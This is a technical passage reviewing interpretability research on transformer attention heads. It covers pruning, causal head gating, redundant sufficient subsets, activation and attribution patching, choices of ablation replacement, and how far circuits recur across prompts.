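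Budhraja and colleagues also kept as many heads in each part of the model as Voita and colleagues had, but chose them at random. Both groups used 2.5 million English–Russian sentence pairs, so their results can be roughly compared. With 75 of 144 heads left, neither method lowered BLEU by more than 0.13. With 26 left, pruning with Voita and colleagues' learned gates lowered BLEU by 0.7, while random selection lowered it by between 1.3 and 2.1. The choice of heads mattered more as fewer remained.

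Retraining can make up for lost heads because a task doesn't dictate what each head must do. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* illustrates this with Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets such as "[()]". The obvious way to predict a closing bracket is to keep a stack of the open ones. Small transformers trained on these strings reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the stack-like attention pattern. The patterns in a two-layer model differed between training runs almost as much as random patterns would (an average squared difference of about 2.2, against 2.85 for random patterns). A two-layer transformer can provably generate a Dyck language while attending equally to every earlier position.

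In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky measured how much the choice of which heads survive pruning varies. They trained BERT five times on each of nine tasks, with a different random start for the final classifier, and pruned each copy as far as they could while keeping 90% of its performance. The five copies agreed only weakly on which heads survived, scoring 0.15 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random selections of the same size, once retrained, mostly did as well as the chosen ones. But each copy had slightly different weights, so the copies may really have relied on different heads.

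### Ten fits of one frozen model

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, remove that uncertainty by keeping every weight of the model frozen. They train only a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head, so that the gated model gives the right text $y$ a high probability after prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

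The inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with $G_h$, so the second term nudges all gates towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if $\lambda$ is negative. Nam and colleagues limit the second term's size so that the first term dominates.

Without the nudge, a gate near 1 would be hard to interpret. The head could be vital, or it could have no effect on the task, in which case the first term doesn't move its gate. The method therefore fits the gates once with $\lambda = 0$, then twice more from that starting point, once with a push towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once with a push towards 0 (giving $G^-$). Comparing $G^+$ and $G^-$ gives each head a label.

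| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

The push towards 0 can close one of the duplicate heads $p$ and $q$, say $q$, and then $p$ has to stay open. The method then labels $p$ facilitating and $q$ irrelevant, although the two heads do the same thing. From another random start, it might close $p$ instead. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the model can do without this head, given the other heads that this fit kept.

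Nam and colleagues ran the procedure on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using syntax problems, commonsense questions and worked maths solutions, with ten random seeds each. The labels predicted the effects of removal well. Switching off the top facilitating heads made the right text less probable, switching off irrelevant heads had little effect, and switching off interfering heads made the right text more probable until there were none left to switch off.

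But the labels often changed with the seed. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering (a score of at least 0.5) in at least one seed. Far fewer kept the same role in all ten. The table shows the share of heads that were facilitating in all ten seeds and the share that were facilitating in at least one.

| Model | Syntax | Commonsense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2% / 72.1% | 3.9% / 56.6% | 38.3% / 81.1% |
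| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% / 67.9% | 4.5% / 75.4% | 24.6% / 75.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7% / 72.8% | 3.0% / 68.2% | 18.3% / 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% / 68.5% | 18.7% / 60.3% | 25.3% / 75.0% |

About 26% of heads were facilitating on syntax overall. If every fit had found the same 26%, both figures in the syntax column would be 26%. If every fit had picked 26% at random, about 95% of heads would have been picked at least once in ten fits and almost none in all ten. The actual averages, 70% and 1.2%, are closer to the random case. In maths, where about 53% of heads were facilitating, random picks would leave only 0.2% in all ten fits, but the actual average is 27%. Maths therefore seems to have a stable core of heads, alongside more interchangeable ones.

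The weights never change and the first term of the loss dominates, so each fit should leave open a set of heads that is sufficient for the task. Different fits leave open different sets, and Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient subsets with little overlap. Some of the difference between sets may be noise, since a gate with an intermediate value can cross the 0.5 threshold between seeds without changing much.

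This is also consistent with the finding that nearly any single head can be removed without breaking the model. If the model still works without head $h$, the remaining heads are a sufficient subset that lacks $h$. So the model can't lose a head that appears in every sufficient subset, and there seem to be very few such heads for syntax. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which reuses the labels, treats a facilitating head as "necessary" for the task. On this evidence, the head is often necessary only to the subset that one fit happened to produce.

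Nam and colleagues allowed for redundancy when they checked their labels against heads that activation patching had identified. They fitted the gates 10 or 20 times per task and took each head's highest facilitation score, because a head can look irrelevant in one fit and matter in another. The heads that patching had identified scored much higher than the rest.

Sufficiency also depends on how the prompt presents the task. In a contrastive version of the method, a single set of gates is fitted to preserve performance when the prompt teaches a task by examples and to destroy it when the prompt gives an instruction. Gates fitted on five word tasks were tested on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with an instruction.

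### Any ten of them will do

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build interchangeability into the definition of a circuit. They look for the smallest set of heads $H$ such that the model does badly without $H$ but recovers when any $K$ heads of $H$ return. With $M$ for all the heads, $B$ for a reduced baseline model and $S$ for the score, recovery means

$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \;\ge\; S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big) \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K$$

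The condition that the model does badly without $H$ is necessary. Otherwise any $K$ heads would qualify, because putting all of them back restores the full model.

Chowdhary and colleagues searched Gemma-9B for such sets with $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, on three yes-or-no tasks. Sets for judging grammar lay mostly in early layers, while those for checking sums were spread through the network. The heads found most consistently were mostly different for each task. The search also returned somewhat different heads across 20 trials of the same task. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that several equivalent circuits may exist, but random sampling in the search could also produce some of that variation.

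The threshold for recovery is low. On arithmetic, the full model scored 0.99, and removing the most sensitive quarter of its layers reduced that to 0.55. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a set of ten heads passes if it raises the score to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, so a set can pass if the information is present there, whether or not the model would have used it to answer.

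### From "suffices" to "is used"

Finding a small subset that is sufficient for a task doesn't show that the model does the task only that way, because other subsets may also be sufficient. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this problem remains even when the search is exhaustive. They trained networks small enough to test every possible subnetwork. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1), and many different subnetworks reproduced its output without error.

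Yavuz found something similar among neurons in pretrained models, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero Simba to the answer "Scar". Copying in the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is "Simba" usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the preference, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Changing an answer this way does not show that a subset is enough to produce one.

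*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves that, for any given transformer, a random, untrained one with four times as many layers and enough extra width can, with high probability, be made to approximate it just by setting some weights to zero. The random network therefore contains a subset of weights sufficient for a task that the full network can't do, so the subset doesn't explain the full network's behaviour. Choosing which weights to remove has taken the place of training. The risk of being misled in this way is smaller in head studies, because removing whole heads allows much less freedom than removing single weights, and the models can already do the task. But the more freedom a method has in choosing what to remove, the weaker the evidence that the subset it finds explains the model's behaviour.

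Heads that are not sufficient on their own can still be important. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests four heads selected from the 192 in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. With only those four left on, the error rate was at or near the chance level of 0.5 on all four tasks. Switching off only those four roughly doubled the error rate on three tasks, for example from 0.22 to 0.43, but barely changed it on the fourth, from 0.05 to 0.07. So on three tasks the four heads mattered a great deal, but the model also needed other heads.

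Testing a subset on its own also changes the input its heads receive. Some might contribute only because the others are missing, as backup heads do. In the seven-head example, the intact model might add the contributions of $a$ and $b$ to those of $c$ and $d$, or it might use only $a$ and $b$, with $c$ and $d$ contributing nothing until $a$ or $b$ is removed. The list of sufficient subsets is the same in both cases. Distinguishing the cases requires measuring what each head contributes while all the others are still on.

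## How to measure a head's effect on one prediction

To measure how much one attention head helps GPT-2 small predict "Mary" on the IOI prompt, an experimenter replaces the head's output, leaves every other head on, and measures how much the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" changes. The replacement can also change the outputs of later components unless the experimenter holds them fixed, and this choice affects the size of the measured effect and sometimes its sign.

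### Total, direct and indirect effects

*The Hydra Effect* defines three effects for a single input. Let $a$ be the replacement output, $m(x)$ the outputs of all later components in the ordinary run, and $\tilde{m}$ their outputs in a run where the head's output is $a$. With $M$ for the later components themselves, the effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total}(h,x) &= LD(x) - LD(x;\; h \leftarrow a) \\
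\text{Direct}(h,x) &= LD(x) - LD(x;\; h \leftarrow a,\; M \leftarrow m(x)) \\
\text{Indirect}(h,x) &= LD(x) - LD(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x),\; M \leftarrow \tilde{m})
\end{aligned}$$

For the total effect, the experimenter replaces the head's output and lets everything after it recompute. For the direct effect, the later components have to repeat their outputs from the ordinary run. For the indirect effect, the head keeps its own output while the later components give the outputs they would have given without it. (*The Hydra Effect* subtracts in the opposite order. Here, a positive effect means that the head favours Mary.)

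The table works this through with made-up numbers. Each entry is one component's contribution to the logit difference, and the replacement output contributes nothing.

| | Ordinary run | Head replaced, rest recomputes | Head replaced, rest frozen | Head kept, rest as if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A later head | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A later MLP block | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
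| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Effect | | Total: 1.0 | Direct: 2.0 | Indirect: −1.0 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. This is exact if the rescaling before the unembedding stays fixed, because the logit difference is then a sum with one term per component. In this example, the later components push the logit difference further toward Mary when the head is missing, which offsets half of the head's direct effect.

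Other heads have no direct effect. The prediction depends only on the residual stream at the last token, so a head that acts at an earlier position can affect it only through later heads that move the information to the last token. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that act at the second "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Their direct effect on the answer is zero, but the model depends on this signal to avoid predicting John.

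### Reading the direct effect off the logits

Direct logit attribution measures direct effects without any intervention. Let $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ be the vectors that the unembedding uses for the two names. A head's contribution to the logit difference is its output projected onto the difference between them:

$$\text{DLA}(h,x) = \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})^{\top}\, G\, \text{Att}_h(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

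The number $\sigma(x)$ measures the size of the final residual stream, and $G$ multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Together they form the final normalisation in models like the one in *The Hydra Effect*. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the entries first, which is also linear.

Suppose the stream had only two entries, with $\sigma = 2$ and no learned factors. Let the head's output be $(3, 1)$, Mary's vector $(2, 0.5)$ and John's $(0.5, 1)$. The head then adds 3.25 to Mary's logit and 1.25 to John's, so it contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, as in the table.

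The formula needs $\sigma(x)$ to stay at its value from the ordinary run. Replacing a head changes the size of the stream, so a recomputed $\sigma$ would rescale every other component's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* shows that, with $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect of replacing a head is the projection of its old output minus that of its new one. If the replacement is zero, this is $\text{DLA}(h,x)$. If the replacement comes from a paired prompt where the head favours John by 2, the direct effect is 4.

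One ordinary run therefore gives the direct effect of every head. The method works on logits because they, unlike probabilities, are sums. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability.

Wang and colleagues looked for heads with large direct effects on IOI prompts. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9) strongly raised the average logit difference, and two others (10.7 and 11.10) lowered it. They counted routes through later MLP blocks as direct, but not routes through later heads, so their measure is slightly broader than direct logit attribution.

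Ranking heads by direct effect favours those at the end of the computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that such a ranking can't find components that affect the prediction only through other components. Finding those requires changing the component and rerunning the rest of the model.

### Corrupting a good run and restoring a bad one

Activation patching does this with a pair of prompts. Let $x$ be the IOI prompt and $x'$ the partner that has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". Either prompt can supply the output that goes into the run on the other. Corrupting a head means putting its output from $x'$ into the run on $x$, to test whether the answer depends on it. Restoring a head means putting its output from $x$ into the run on $x'$, to test whether it is enough to bring "Mary" back. The effect of corrupting a head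 is the quantity $E(h, x)$ defined earlier. With $LD$ still standing for Mary's logit minus John's, the effect of restoring it is

$$LD(x';\; h \leftarrow h(x)) - LD(x')$$

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two procedures noising and denoising, and stress that they are not symmetric. For example, noising a head might lower the logit difference on $x$ from 3.5 to 1.5, an effect of 2, while denoising the same head might raise the logit difference on $x'$ only from −3.5 to −3.0, an effect of 0.5. Both are total effects, but the rest of the model is processing $x$ in the first case and $x'$ in the second.

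The difference is largest when two heads feed one later component. The table covers two cases, one where the component works only if both heads give it the right signal, and one where the right signal from either head is enough.

| The later component needs | Corrupting one head | Restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Breaks the answer | Has no effect |
| Either signal | Has no effect | Brings the answer back |

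A study that only corrupts single heads will miss both heads in the second row, while one that only restores single heads will miss both in the first row.

Restoring one component can bring the answer back even when the model also needs other components to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". The head is still necessary, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". A successful restoration therefore identifies a point that the needed information passes through, but not the steps that produced it.

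Restoring can also give a false positive. On the corrupted prompt, the model gives "John" a much higher logit than "Mary", so a patch that merely disrupts the model's processing can bring the two logits closer together. The logit difference then rises from −3.5 towards 0, although the patch has restored nothing. Looking at Mary's logit separately would reveal the problem.

### From drug trials to attention heads

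Activation patching is an application of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. The standard example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects their disease, so part of the drug's effect on the disease passes through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models, treating a change to the prompt as the cause and a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

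In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measure an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect of this edit is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

To see how much of that runs through one component, they use two further measurements:

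- The natural direct effect comes from changing the word to "man" while holding the component at its value for "nurse".
- The natural indirect effect comes from leaving "nurse" in the prompt but giving the component its value for "man".

Activation patching measures the natural indirect effect when it corrupts a head. The terminology is confusing because Vig and colleagues' indirect effect runs from the prompt through the head to the output, while the one in *The Hydra Effect* runs from the head through later components to the output. When Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, and Wu and Barez say that patching measures an indirect effect, they mean what the definitions above call a total effect.

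Vig and colleagues tested attention heads with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They patched in attention weights, rather than head outputs, from the same prompt ending in "he". In GPT-2 small, patching ten well-chosen heads had as much effect on average as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the result for all 144 included some cancellation.

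Vig and colleagues mainly report averages over many prompts, much as a drug trial averages over many patients. A trial has to average because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But as Vig and colleagues point out, a model can process the same text under any number of interventions. Researchers can therefore measure a head's effect on one prediction exactly, for a given replacement.

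### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component it tests. The IOI prompt has 14 tokens, so testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 runs. That is manageable, but testing individual neurons on longer prompts can take too many runs to be practical. For a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

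Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by treating the logit difference as a straight line in each head's output:

$$\hat{E}(h,x) = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial LD(x)}{\partial h(x)}$$

The first factor is how much the head's output differs between the two prompts. The second is how strongly the logit difference responds to a small change in that output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give both factors for every component. Their product estimates the head's total effect, because the gradient covers every path to the output, including those through later components.

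The estimate fails where the response isn't linear. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways it can miss an important component. One involves the query and key vectors, which a head compares to set its attention weights. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", a tiny change to its query barely moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But swapping in the whole query from the other prompt might still move the weight to "John". To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for later steps.

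The other failure occurs when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

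Attribution patching's estimates can have large errors in practice. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as the true effects. Ranking connections by their estimated effects still recovered previously published circuits better overall than a slower method that patches connections one by one.

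Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network after the patched component. With $\delta = h(x') - h(x)$, the largest part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the component's output. These describe how the slope itself changes as the patch takes effect. For MLP neurons, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the nonlinearity at the neuron therefore made the estimates worse.

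They also measured the estimates' average error for the five components with the largest true effects in each task. The table gives this error as a percentage of the range of true effects, with the log-probability of the correct token as the outcome. The middle column uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at ten points between the component's two values. The method in the last column adds the second-order term in five smaller steps.

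| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | Too costly | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | Too costly | 48.7% |

The fact tasks corrupt the prompt with a random word, while the IOI tasks only swap names, which may partly explain the fact tasks' larger errors. Averaging the slope at more points should make the estimate converge on the exact effect, so the remaining errors for Pythia and Gemma are surprisingly high.

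Even on GPT-2's IOI prompts, where attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, it missed head 4.11, which is known to detect repeated names. This head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in one test on GPT-2. Exact patches on the right few components could therefore remove most of the error.

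Integrated gradients are expensive in this form because each head needs its own series of runs. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the method that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, avoids this by moving the whole input from one prompt to the other. With $z$ and $z'$ for the token embeddings of $x$ and $x'$, and $m$ steps, a head's score is

$$\hat{E}_{\text{IG}}(h,x) = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial LD\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial h}$$

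With $m = 1$, this is ordinary attribution patching. With more steps, it also includes gradients at points away from the original prompt, where a saturated component may respond again. The compute required grows with $m$ but not with the number of heads.

EAP-IG doesn't converge on the activation-patching effect of a single head, because at every intermediate step all the other components have changed too, whereas activation patching changes one head and starts from the ordinary run. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* still reports that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits than plain attribution patching on many tasks, though circuits from exact patching are sometimes more faithful than either.

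The benefit of using more steps is less clear for a single prompt. When Wu and Barez looked for circuits behind single exam questions, more steps didn't improve the results. They attribute this to noise in the gradient, which averages out over a dataset but not on one question, and to components acting in combination.

For a single prediction, these estimates are best used to make a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues rank components by attribution patching and then patch the top ones exactly. Exact patching reveals any shortlisted components whose effects were overestimated, but it can't recover important components left off the list.

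### The same arithmetic in pruning

Attribution patching looks very much like the score that Michel and colleagues use for pruning:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

Replacing $h(x')$ with zero in the attribution patching formula leaves the head's output multiplied by a gradient, as in $I_h$. Kramár and colleagues mention the work on $I_h$ as an earlier use of a similar formula. The attribution patching score and $I_h$ differ in four design choices.

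| | Pruning score $I_h$ | Attribution patching on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero | The head's output on a paired prompt |
| Outcome | Loss on the correct output | Usually the logit difference between two answers |
| Sign | Discarded | Kept |
| Inputs | Average over a dataset | One pair of prompts |

Suppose one head adds 3 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" on every IOI prompt. Attribution patching gives it a score of zero because it doesn't change the difference between the two logits. But $I_h$ can be high, because GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, so raising both names relative to the rest of the vocabulary still lowers the loss. Removing this head could therefore hurt the model, even though the head doesn't explain why the answer was Mary and not John.

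A second head adds 1 to Mary's logit on the original prompt and 1 to John's on the paired one. Attribution patching gives it a score of 2, however confident the model is. The loss responds much less when the model is confident. If the two names were the only possible answers, the loss would be $\ln(1 + e^{-LD})$, and its slope would have size

$$\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial LD} \right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{LD}}$$

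This is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.03 at a logit difference of 3.5, so the same contribution counts about 17 times as much on the undecided prompt. $I_h$ gives most weight to what heads do where the model is unsure. That makes sense for choosing heads to remove while preserving the model's score, but it makes $I_h$ a poor guide to which heads produced a confident answer.

Attribution patching gives negative scores to heads such as 10.7 and 11.10, which make the correct name less likely, whereas $I_h$ drops the sign. Michel and colleagues also divide the scores in each layer by their overall size, so the results no longer estimate a change in loss.

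You can't tell from the method's name which of these quantities a study reports. When they study a whole task, Kramár and colleagues and Syed and colleagues both average the absolute values of attribution-patching scores over prompt pairs. The result is a dataset-level importance, much closer to $I_h$ than to an explanation of one answer.

### Choosing what replaces the head

The replacement value affects what a measured effect means more than the other three choices do. Replacing the head's output with zero matches what pruning does. Mueller calls zero generally unprincipled for explaining a model, except for units whose default value is zero, but that objection doesn't apply to a test of deletion. An engineer could also put a constant vector in the head's place with little added computation, and that constant would then be the right replacement to test.

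When a head's effect is measured with a pair of prompts, the result depends on the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Pairing it with an Italian version identifies components that carry information about the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies those that carry information about the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" identifies components that select which fact to recall. The same head on the same prompt can have a large effect with one second prompt and none with another, so a reported effect means little unless the second prompt is also given.

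A good partner doesn't always exist. Li and Janson note that researchers have to design pairs by hand for each task, and that it may be impossible to find suitable ones for more general behaviour. Their alternative, optimal ablation, uses the least damaging constant described earlier. For a dataset $D$, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\; h \leftarrow a),\; f(x)\big)$$

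Here $f(x)$ is the full model's output, and the loss measures how far the altered model's output is from it. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than $a^*$, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term.

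On IOI prompts, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as using a random input. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. If they are right, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component does not come from losing the information it carried.

The choice also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from paired prompts, which had the same sentences with different random names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and random inputs, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. So a pruning study that uses zero ablation and a causal study that uses paired prompts would produce partly different rankings, even if they measured the same outcome on the same prompts.

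An experimenter can't fit the constant for optimal ablation to one prediction alone. If $D$ contained a single prompt and the experimenter replaced the head only at the last token, the best constant would be the head's own output, and the measured effect would be zero. The constant has to come from a wider set of prompts, so even the effect on one prediction depends on which other prompts the experimenter counts as the same task.

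## What averages hide and how far the important heads vary between inputs

Suppose an experimenter measures three heads on 100 inputs. The model gets every input right, with the correct answer 1.5 logits ahead of the wrong one. Removing head A shrinks this margin by 2.0 on five inputs and has no effect on the other 95. Removing head B shrinks it by 0.1 on every input. Removing head C shrinks it by 1.0 on half of the inputs and widens it by 1.0 on the other half.

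Head A's mean effect is $5 \times 2.0 / 100 = 0.10$ logits. The table gives this and three other scores for each head. The last row uses the loss for a choice between two answers, $\ln(1 + e^{-LD})$.

| Effect of removing the head | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop in margin, with sign | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean change in margin, ignoring sign | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | 5 | 0 | 0 |
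| Mean rise in loss | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.075 |

A and B have the same signed mean, and C's is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Michel and colleagues do in $I_h$, gives C the highest score, but A and B still tie. Accuracy falls only when A is removed, because five margins drop to −0.5. That result depends on the starting margin. If it were 0.9, removing C would make 50 answers wrong, while removing A would still affect only five.

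Several scores together would distinguish these three heads, but no combination of averages shows which five inputs depend on A, because a fourth head whose removal causes a 2.0-logit drop on five different inputs would have exactly the same scores. A is the most important of the three heads for explaining the answer on any of the five inputs that depend on it, and it is irrelevant to the other 95 answers.

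A dataset average describes each input fairly well if most real heads behave like B, but not if many behave like A or C. In some studies, the same components matter on nearly every input, while in others the important heads change from one token to the next.

### Components that recur across prompts

Li and Subramani looked for recurring components in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used EAP-IG, which estimates patching effects from gradients, to score every head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts per task. The top 10% of components on prompt $i$ formed that prompt's circuit $C_i$. Components in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit $S$.

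Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6%, and 78.4% with a second scoring method, RelP (relevance patching). If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the model, almost no component would appear in half of the circuits, so reuse would be close to zero. Reuse is lower when components must appear in more of the circuits. With EAP-IG, components that appear in at least 85% of the circuits make up 60.8% of a prompt's circuit on average, and those that appear in every circuit make up 38.5%.

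This procedure would overlook a head like A, which could be decisive on five prompts in a hundred, far below the 50% threshold. A head like B could pass easily because the top 10% depends on rank, so a head with a tiny effect on every prompt is included whenever enough other components have smaller effects.

Li and Subramani found a possible case of this problem when they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B using features instead of components. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express the residual stream as a combination of a few learned directions. On IOI, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts, yet removing them all left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features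 encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each prompt's top 10% contains at least four times as many features as the recurring set.

### How much of the reuse comes from heads

MLP blocks account for much of the reuse. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. A prompt's circuit contains 24 components, and under EAP-IG about 22 of them are typically MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, so high reuse is almost guaranteed. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the task circuits in the two Gemma models, so we can learn very little about heads from these models' reuse figures.

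The Llama and Qwen models have more heads in their circuits. Li and Subramani don't report reuse for heads alone, but their component counts limit what it can be. In Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, every prompt's circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks and 42 of the 672 heads. The task's circuit contains the same 28 blocks and about 32 heads, so at most about 76% of a prompt's heads (32 of 42) can be in it. Each of those 32 heads appears on at least half of the prompts, so the average share is at least about 38% (16 of 42). For the model's other five tasks, the upper limit is between about 73% and 86%.

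Heads recur far more than they would by chance, but probably less than the headline figure suggests. Only 17 components of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in addition and to the names in IOI. These two roles are general enough to be useful on almost any input.

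A component can also be consistent within a task because every task needs it. To test for this, Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy each task lost when they zeroed its own circuit and when they zeroed other tasks' circuits. The difference, which they call the specificity gap, was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as zeroing the task's own.

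Addition was an exception. In a comparison limited to components that appear in every prompt's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy when the components it didn't share with another task were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

### EAP-IG and RelP choose different components

The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task and model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. This index is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.23 share about 37% of their components. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

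EAP-IG and RelP produced very different circuits for IOI in Gemma 2 2B. MLP blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit, while heads made up 81% of the RelP circuit. The RelP circuit had about 17 heads, each in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts, so some heads do recur across prompts on this task.

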